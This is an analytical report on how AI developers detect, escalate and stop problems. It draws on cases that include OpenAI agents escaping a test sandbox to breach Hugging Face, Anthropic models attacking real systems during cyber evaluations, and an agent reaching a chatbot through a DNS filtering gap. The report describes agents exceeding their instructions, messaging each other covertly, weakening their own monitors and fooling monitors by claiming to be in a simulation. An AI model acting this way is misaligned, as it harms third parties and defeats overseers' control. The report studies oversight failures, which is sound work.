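An evaluation could miss the first bug because the drop in score could be smaller than the usual variation from chance. Suppose a model without the bug gets 80% of the questions right on a 500-question test. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points from one run to the next. If the bug affected 0.8% of replies and made each of those wrong, it would lower the score by only about 0.6 points. The test would need roughly 16,000 questions for that drop to be twice the typical chance variation.

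The real bug was harder to detect than this, since Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. But at the 16% peak, the same calculation gives a drop of up to about 13 points, which a test of 500 questions would easily detect. The test would have to send its questions through the same servers as customers' requests, and Anthropic was not running its quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It has since promised to do so.

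The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected much more than others. Users who reported that the product had got worse for them and users who reported no change were both correct.

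Anthropic's privacy rules limit how and when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. This made it hard for the engineers to identify the problem by reading Claude's answers. An engineer could have recognised a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer at once, but first needed permission to see the answer. This loss of direct information came from the privacy rules rather than from automation, so removing automation would not have restored it.

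One of the later bugs had been present for months without doing much visible harm, because a workaround that engineers introduced for a related problem in December 2024 happened to hide it. The bug appeared when they removed the workaround in August, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. Bainbridge described the same danger in industrial plants, where automatic corrections could conceal a developing problem, but in this case people wrote the correction and decided to remove it.

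Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. This could support the critics, but missing automation is a better explanation. Staff also had users' complaints, and running fewer evaluations would not have made those easier to interpret. Anthropic lacked sensitive tests on the live service and a way to connect complaints to recent changes. On August 29, for instance, complaints rose sharply on the day of the traffic change, and nobody immediately linked the two.

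Users complained again the next year. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes these complaints to three separate changes, all resolved by April 20, 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different share of traffic on its own schedule, so users again reported very different symptoms. The changes were to the products built around the model, so tests of the model alone would probably have missed them. The recurrence suggests that the earlier remedies were incomplete. They may still have helped, but nobody has published how many other faults they caught in between.

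### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the agents could find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran them without its usual product safeguards to see their full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

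OpenAI had several warnings, and the earliest one that anybody noticed came from people. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a shared message board, although the agents were supposed to work separately, and that there were cases of unauthorized internet access. The company's technical report on the incident describes what followed.

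On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Another alert came on July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked out a shared system. Responders then discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the system. They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about.

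Tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed, or what the communication between agents meant. Within a day, agents were back on the internet. The intrusion at Hugging Face took place from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

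At 12:03 UTC on July 19, another alert reported unusual activity on OpenAI's own network that was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. On July 20, they found login credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI system. OpenAI did not connect the two events until then.

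#### Monitors that were not running

The monitors that OpenAI used on its internal coding agents did not run on these tests. The test scores would not have revealed the break-in either, because it did not raise them. OpenAI also had records showing that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, but it noticed this only in the investigation afterwards.

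OpenAI says that the monitoring system it was running in late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the monitor reads what agents write as they work, and some agents had written that attacking Hugging Face might be outside their instructions. But OpenAI also improved the monitor's recall for this retrospective analysis using what it had learned from the incident, so the result benefited from hindsight.

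OpenAI also gives no false positive rate for this kind of work, where agents are supposed to carry out attacks. A page would not necessarily have stopped the run. On June 27, people received an alert, investigated it, found the message board, and let the agents continue. OpenAI has since written stricter rules on when to stop, and in doing so acknowledged that better detection would not have been enough.

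Poor escalation therefore explains this case best, followed by missing automation. Critics of automation cannot easily cite it as an example of staff who knew too little because they watched only a dashboard, since a team saw the behaviour first-hand in May and its observation led to no effective response. Automated alerts led to the action OpenAI took on July 5 and July 19, although the company understood the agents' activity only after it had become very disruptive.

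One version of the critics' argument is still plausible. OpenAI says that all current leading models cheat on tests, so staff who run huge numbers of automated tests may come to see agents probing their limits as normal. The operators at Moerdijk made a similar mistake when they treated alarms and pressure swings as part of an ordinary start-up. In OpenAI's case this is only a guess, because the company has not published the on-call staff's reasons.

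Outsiders have not filled that gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, wrote a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. Their analysis therefore leaves out the decisions in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the company's technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "could have" in the technical report it released the same day.

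Extending monitors to all such tests will help only if the monitors keep working. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of the system that monitored them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Intrusions that nobody had looked for

Anthropic learned of its own incidents because OpenAI disclosed one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models, instructed to attack fictional targets, gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Both companies believed the models had no such access.

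OpenAI made its disclosure on July 21. On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24, it had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April. On July 27, it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

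The quickest detection in any of these cases came from an outside company's software. One of the models had uploaded a harmful program to a public software library, and the library's automated security system removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had installed and run it. The removal didn't lead anyone to trace the program to Anthropic.

Anthropic had records of what its models had done, but rarely checked them. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but says it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, using software. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. A random 1% sample of those runs would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have about a 47% chance. The software would also need to recognise the problem.

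#### Casar's criticism

Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. He pointed out that the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure, and argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions, including whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23 and who, if anyone, was responsible for checking the network logs.

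Anthropic describes its review as proactive and emphasises that it found the incidents itself, without hearing from the victims. That is accurate, and it could have avoided bad news by leaving the transcripts unreviewed. But Casar's criticism is mostly right. Anthropic says that its monitoring work had not covered evaluations, especially those run with third parties. The claim that its systems would never have found the incidents is harder to establish, because Anthropic was already extending its monitoring to other kinds of work, though nobody can say when it would have reached these tests.

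Casar had also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents. There was a fourth, an intrusion from January 2026, which Anthropic's July review had missed. In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that the review had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and that the search had missed some tests with internet access. Staff found the transcripts of these tests in August while preparing material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently.

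Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. At one minute each, a person working full time would need more than 75 years to read them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The number of transcripts supports the defenders' claim that people could not have done the job without automation, but the result depends on Claude's ability to recognise misbehaviour by other versions of Claude.

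One test gives some reason to doubt that ability. Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the incident with the harmful software, though it caught the other cases. In the missed incident, the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this.

People had made a similar mistake. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because the models had written that their targets were simulated. It later called that claim too strong. Researchers edited the evidence the model saw and reran parts of the incident involving harmful software. Clearer signs that the model was on the real internet did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Staff had read the original transcripts directly, but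 they needed an experiment to interpret them correctly.

Anthropic also could not simply have used its existing product safeguards. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked the first three incidents, but they would also have blocked the tests, because the test instructions alone were enough to trigger the filters. Auto mode, the command checker in Claude Code, would have stopped two of the three incidents but blocked only 7% of the model's actions in the other. Anthropic says the live monitors it built after the July disclosure reliably catch this behaviour, but its engineers already knew what to look for when they built them.

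A lack of automation best explains these incidents. Nobody took a score as evidence that the tests were safe, and Anthropic has disclosed no early warning that staff failed to pass on. Poor escalation would become a better explanation if Anthropic answered yes to Casar's question about unusual activity.

### How long recognition took

The length of a detection lag depends on what counts as a company recognising the incident. For the Hugging Face case, the table lists the agents' unauthorised messages separately from the intrusion, because staff saw the messages long before OpenAI acted on what they meant. The dates come from the companies' own accounts.

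| Case | What automated measures showed | What people knew first-hand | Who noticed | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Good scores and A/B results | Some testers felt it was off | Users, and staff watching their feedback | About 3 days |
| Claude routing bug, 2025 | No clear fault | Users complained from early August | Users | About 3 weeks until an investigation; 30 days until the first fix |
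| Claude's two later bugs, 2025 | No clear fault | Users saw odd replies | Users and engineers | No more than 8 to 18 days, depending on the bug and model |
| OpenAI agents' unauthorised messages, 2026 | Alerts on June 27 and July 5 | A team saw some in late May | An internal team, then on-call staff | About 2 weeks until staff saw them; about 10 weeks until OpenAI grasped their importance |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | An alert on July 19 about other activity | No known first-hand knowledge at OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days |
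| Anthropic's first three test intrusions, 2026 | Only a sample of transcripts reviewed | None disclosed | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth test intrusion, 2026 | The July search missed it | None disclosed | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | At least 6 months |

The lags do not get longer as developers use more automated monitoring. The shortest was for the GPT-4o update, where OpenAI had relied on its metrics against the testers' advice, and the longest was for tests that Anthropic hardly monitored. But the comparison is weak because some faults were easier to see than others. The sycophantic update generally reached ChatGPT's users and showed in ordinary conversation, whereas the routing bug at first affected fewer than one request in 100.

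Whether the people affected could complain also mattered. ChatGPT and Claude users knew which company's product they were using and could report problems to it. The organisations that Anthropic's models attacked had no such connection to the tests, and the two that Anthropic reached did not know about the intrusions. Hugging Face did notice, but it and OpenAI established where the attack had come from only nine days after the first compromise on July 11, with help from OpenAI's own investigation. Complaints are a useful check on a product, but a developer can't depend on them to reveal what its models do to third parties.

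The long lags in these tests are a poor guide to products in everyday use, because both companies had deliberately removed safeguards and the tests rewarded persistence in attacking systems. When OpenAI later repeated its test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. A customer-service assistant also has far fewer opportunities to break into another company's systems.

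However, a developer has much better access to its own tests than to its customers' conversations. It can keep every transcript without the privacy limits that slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025, and it can stop a run without cutting off a paying customer. Anthropic's two longest lags occurred despite these advantages. The transcripts of its first three intrusions were available for up to three months, and once Anthropic searched for this kind of behaviour, it found all three in about a day.

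## Stopping, suspending and rolling back

If a developer recognises a problem but cannot correct it narrowly, it has to choose between stopping much of what it has deployed and letting the problem continue while it investigates.

The table lists the main interventions, starting with the coarsest. The speeds are rough and assume the developer runs the model on its own computers.

| Intervention | What else it stops | Who can order it | How fast it works |
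|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all work of one kind | Harmless work, including safety research | The developer's managers | Hours to stop, days or weeks to restart |
| Suspend a product or feature | Every harmless use of it | The developer, or a government with the legal power | Hours |
| Return to an earlier version | Every improvement since that version | The developer | About a day for a large service |
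| Ban an account | The customer's legitimate work | The developer's staff or software | Seconds, once someone or something decides |
| Limit a capability to vetted users | Legitimate work by everyone else | The developer, usually before release | At once for those it excludes; vetting takes longer |
| Block one action or conversation | One task, which may be legitimate | Software, under rules that staff set | Seconds to minutes, sometimes after the action |

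Returning to an earlier version can be slow. OpenAI said it needed around 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had to keep the service stable during the change.

The effect of an account ban depends on who holds the account. Banning an individual stops only that person, who may then open another account, while banning a company that has built a product on the model cuts off all of that company's customers. A supplier can also withdraw selected services from one customer, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit in 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a milder measure, in which the Astra model refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

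OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work later. This kind of limit works before any harm occurs and doesn't depend on detecting it. However, it also keeps those abilities from honest security specialists outside the group, and OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

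### Why a costly stop comes too late

Relying on blunt interventions weakens a developer's control even when they work perfectly, because their cost makes people reluctant to use them. Suppose stopping a service costs C, and there is a probability p that the service is causing harm that would cost L. If stopping would prevent all of that harm, continuing has an expected cost of pL, so stopping is worthwhile only when p is greater than C/L.

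With L at $50 million and C at $1 million, the threshold is 2%. If the only available stop is less targeted and costs $10 million, the threshold rises to 20%. A warning that staff think has a 10% chance of being right would justify the $1 million stop but not the $10 million one. They will wait for better evidence, and if the warning was right, the harm will continue while they wait.

The same threshold determines how many false alarms are worth tolerating. At a 2% threshold, a developer can make up to 49 unnecessary stops for each necessary one and still break even, compared with only four at 20%.

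Late detection raises the thresholds further. If half the harm has happened before anyone can act, acting can prevent only the remaining $25 million, and the thresholds double to 4% and 40%.

The developer may also weigh the costs differently from everyone else, because it loses revenue when it stops a service, while other people may suffer most of the harm if it doesn't. If it expects to bear only $10 million of a $50 million loss, its threshold for the cheaper stop is 10%, and the $10 million stop never saves it money. This is a good reason to give someone else the power to order a stop, although an authority that bears none of the cost of stopping may order one too readily.

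Governments are starting to acquire the power to stop AI systems. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). That power may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain incidents, but the bill was still in committee in early September.

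### Suspending Claude Fable 5 and restricting Grok

The US government had already used another route, export controls. At 5:21pm Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a directive covering two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), the directive required it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day, while its other models kept running.

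The government therefore required a suspension, but a narrower one than Anthropic carried out. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown, and that Anthropic cut off everyone to make sure it complied. The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Inosoft's *On official instructions, Anthropic Fable 5 is taken off the grid* (2026) attributes the directive to the Department of Commerce, which is plausible because that department administers most US export controls on commercial technology.

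Anthropic could not suspend access only for foreign nationals without knowing which users were foreign nationals. *Claude Fable 5 Update* (2026) reports that the company considered a real-time nationality filter technically unworkable, and that Fable 5 was still offline ten days later. By August 31, Anthropic was again referring to customers who used the model.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. These would allow a narrower suspension next time, but every user would have to give up some privacy. This suspension was broad because Anthropic's service did not separate users by nationality, the criterion in the directive. Automated monitoring was not the cause.

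xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, was able to suspend a single feature. On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on the social network X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and stopped the account from replying in text, though at first it still produced images. The company said a few days later that the faulty update had been active for 16 hours, and that old code had made Grok echo the views in users' posts, including extremist ones.

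xAI's engineers had to run experiments to find which lines in Grok's instructions were responsible. Until they had done so, they could not remove only those lines, and leaving the account running would have produced more of the same posts. Most of the replies they switched off would probably have been harmless, but the restriction gave them time to find a narrower fix.

### A repair that made things worse

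A narrow repair is dangerous if the people making it have misunderstood the fault. On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when its automated order system malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, described the malfunction in a 2013 order.

Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. All the servers still held a function that the firm no longer used, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched this function on. When customers' orders arrived that morning, the eighth server ran the old function and kept sending orders to the market without recording that the customers' orders had already been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades.

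Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because those servers were left with the old function too and began to behave like the eighth.

Shutting down the whole system would have been better than removing the code, though blunter. This is consistent with Ashby's law, since a shutdown stops the system whatever the fault is. A developer that does not understand a fault should probably stop the service first and attempt a precise repair later, provided it can accept the consequences of stopping.

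Knight also had a warning before the market opened that morning, when its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error involving the old function. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Nor had it asked a second technician to check the installation. More automation could have helped, such as a program to check that all eight servers held the same code, or one to halt trading when the firm's positions passed a limit.

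### OpenAI's two pauses

The most disruptive stops at AI companies have been pauses in developing and testing models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped its frontier models from running research-cluster jobs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for a score, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks.

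OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, and on September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, which suggests that the restrictions had interrupted some of that work too.

The second pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in training was trying to identify a blog post's author using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network locations, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

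This response was very broad, given that one agent had reached one chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that its safety argument for this work assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Once that assumption failed for one run, OpenAI had reason to doubt every other run that depended on it.

The monitoring also had weaknesses. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and that the monitors had underrated the severity of some. In some cases, OpenAI's process for interpreting alerts treated an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as a sign that it had not reached an outside service.

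This pause fits the critics' claim that staff who depend on alerts end up with blunt choices better than the other pauses and suspensions here. OpenAI could not safely pause only the affected runs because it did not know how many similar escapes its monitors had rated too low. But the monitor detected the September 20 escape within about 15 minutes, and without it OpenAI might have let the runs continue for much longer.

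In the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it ended the second pause on October 1, resuming training and internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed these before restarting. The broad pause therefore exposed flaws that repairing the DNS filter alone would not have fixed.

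The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Anthropic made narrower pauses that summer. It stopped its cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, paused higher-risk training environments. It told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of some training environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Pausing only the risky environments disrupts less work than pausing everything, but a developer can do this only if it can sort its environments by risk.

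In November 2026, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as proactive rather than a response to a particular risk. A company can plan for a proactive stop and move staff to other work beforehand, whereas an emergency stop leaves people and computers idle. Amodei still wrote of "costly delays".

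### Blocking a single action

Automation also gives developers much finer control than people could exercise by hand. After disclosing its test intrusions in July, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends that task and alerts a person, while all other tests continue.

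Anthropic had to modify the classifier for use in training. If a model loses its reward whenever a classifier stops it, it may learn to avoid detection rather than to behave well. Ending every flagged task could therefore make the model harder to control later.

OpenAI monitors its customers' agents with a system that can stop a single conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent continues to work. A harmful action may therefore be complete before the system responds, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. Whether the system can stop an agent also depends on how the customer's software connects to OpenAI. It can stop the agent on some connections but only send an alert on others, and it does not cover one of OpenAI's main interfaces.

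ChatGPT users can often read what the monitor found and let the agent continue, but a conversation on OpenAI's API cannot resume once the system stops it. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* adds that if a customer has chosen not to let the company keep its data, OpenAI cannot give a detailed explanation. The customer then has to inspect the agent's work without knowing what prompted the stop.

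Even an imperfect filter can let a developer act on an early warning that is too weak to justify a shutdown. Suppose a filter costs $100,000 and would prevent 80% of the $50 million loss in the earlier example. Using it is better than doing nothing if the chance of harm exceeds 0.25%. A complete shutdown costing $1 million is better than the filter only if that chance exceeds 9%, and one costing $10 million only if it exceeds 99%. The developer can therefore reserve a shutdown for cases where the filter would probably fail.

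The calculation assumes that staff know what to filter. If they don't, the developer still needs a broader stop while it works out what is happening.

Fine control also takes resources every day, whereas a shutdown takes none until someone uses it. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. At that rate, 55 days of monitoring uses as much computing as the monitored models use in 11 days, the length of the second pause. A pause also takes up researchers' time and delays releases, which this comparison leaves out.

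### The 30-minute rule and automatic shutdown

Under a new OpenAI rule for severe alerts in its research, software pages the safety, security and research teams if the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, before the rule was introduced, staff investigated an alert and let the run continue.

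This sets a very low threshold for pausing. People who are 90% sure an alert is false must still pause, which makes sense only if a pause does less than a tenth of the harm they fear. That is reasonable for a few severe alerts about agents that might attack other companies, but it would be a poor rule for every suspicious reply from a chatbot.

The 30 minutes do not include the time it takes to raise the alert. OpenAI aims to issue one within 30 minutes of its system detecting something concerning, so an agent could have about an hour even if everyone meets their targets. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped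 it by hand.

If that alert was severe enough for the rule to apply, staff should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the escape, unless they had ruled out a real problem. The reason they took so much longer is not public. They may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, which would be automation bias. Or they may have been still investigating, or unsure who could give the order. Mediafax reports that the delay led OpenAI to review its procedures for intervening.

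Even a team that follows the rule perfectly will sometimes be too slow. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so half an hour of checking would have cost around $300 million. OpenAI says its eventual goal is a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

Automatic shutdown is faster, but it causes more unnecessary stops. Suppose a developer gets 40 severe alerts a year, of which four are real, and each unnecessary stop costs $50,000. Suppose also that staff take 30 minutes to review each alert and correctly dismiss 30 of the 36 false ones. An automatic shutdown would stop all 40 activities immediately. This would add 30 unnecessary stops, at a cost of $1.5 million, and save half an hour on each of the four real problems. It would therefore be worthwhile if a real problem did more than $750,000 of damage an hour.

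A developer can improve on both options by making stops easy to reverse. If software pauses a training run immediately and staff can restart it from the same point, a false alarm delays the work by half an hour, and the case for automatic pauses becomes much stronger. But some jobs can't wait that long. A hospital may need an answer at once, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than if the move had finished. For those jobs, the developer needs to decide in advance where the agent can safely stop.

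An automatic shutdown also adds software that can fail, and nobody will notice the fault until the shutdown is needed. Developers should test it from time to time by triggering it on real runs, and have staff practise stopping the same runs by hand.

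## Military automation before modern AI

Long before modern AI, armed forces had weapons that could fire unless a person stopped them, and they hold formal inquiries when those weapons kill the wrong people. The best-documented cases involve the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system of radars, computers and launchers that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threats and a person must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person halts the engagement.

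Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for fighting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and radar tracks are easier to misjudge, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

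The 1991 Gulf War gave the US Army great confidence in automatic missile defense. Intercepting Iraq's Scud missiles was too fast and complicated for people to manage step by step, so crews switched to automatic mode. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

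### A British Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder and American witness statements.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They queried it with IFF (identification friend or foe), which signals an aircraft to send a coded reply, and got none. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

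The computer classified missiles partly by their flight path, and the Tornado's descent met its criteria, which were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The RAF board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider airspace picture. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer was firing by itself. The board does not name the firing mode, but it says the crew launched the missile, which suggests the semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues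 also report that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed an engagement that the computer had proposed in error.

Having a human decide whether to fire did little to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, so waiting might have saved it. But waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also investigated and found that the crew had fired in line with procedures and the rules of engagement.

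### An American F-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that the computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which would give people a second look at each target.

Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F-18, and the missile killed its pilot.

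The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush. In Leveson's terms, he acted on a wrong model of the process. The new safeguard let people hold back a launch, but it also turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. AI companies could make the same mistake if they added a human approval step without making sure the approvers knew what their approval would trigger.

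An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and attributes it to hindsight. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F-18, since the system had reported their target as a missile. People in that position cannot learn from their error until someone else traces it back to them.

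The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get authorisation before a ballistic missile hits, so Hawley says the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. This was a crude way to keep control, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

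### Two errors in eleven engagements

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot crews in the war engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Adding the two aircraft gives Hawley's total of 11 engagements.

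Friendly aircraft were therefore the victims in 18% of engagements. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The share of engagements matters to a commander deciding whether to believe a particular warning, while the rate per sortie matters to a pilot judging the risk of the next flight. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only two errors, and the underlying rates could easily have been several times higher or lower.

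The figures differ because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have been only about 0.2% of engagements. The Board said that Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and suited this war poorly. Automated monitors face the same problem of rare targets when they look for a few harmful conversations among millions.

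The nine successful engagements are as much evidence for automation as the two shootdowns are against it. Nobody knows how many aircraft or missiles the crews would have hit with less automation. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people trying to manage every engagement.

### Trust, training and crew roles

The official inquiries blamed many factors besides the computer. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, the aircraft's route and misleading instructions about flying without IFF. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems did not share information well. It also warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

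The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would have helped the Tornado's crew only if the battery had also had better information. If Hawley is right about the false track, better IFF would probably not have saved the F-18, because there was no aircraft where the radar reported a missile.

Hawley puts more of the blame on how the Army prepared its crews. Their main job was to watch a system that rarely required them to act. An Army general described it to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and asked how to get people to be vigilant at the right time. Hawley, like Bainbridge, answered that nobody should expect people to stay vigilant for long.

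After 1991, the Army had cut training and put less experienced people in its crews. It drilled them in set procedures and judged them on whether they could follow them, which did little to prepare them for an ambiguous track. The Army also reassigned people before they became proficient.

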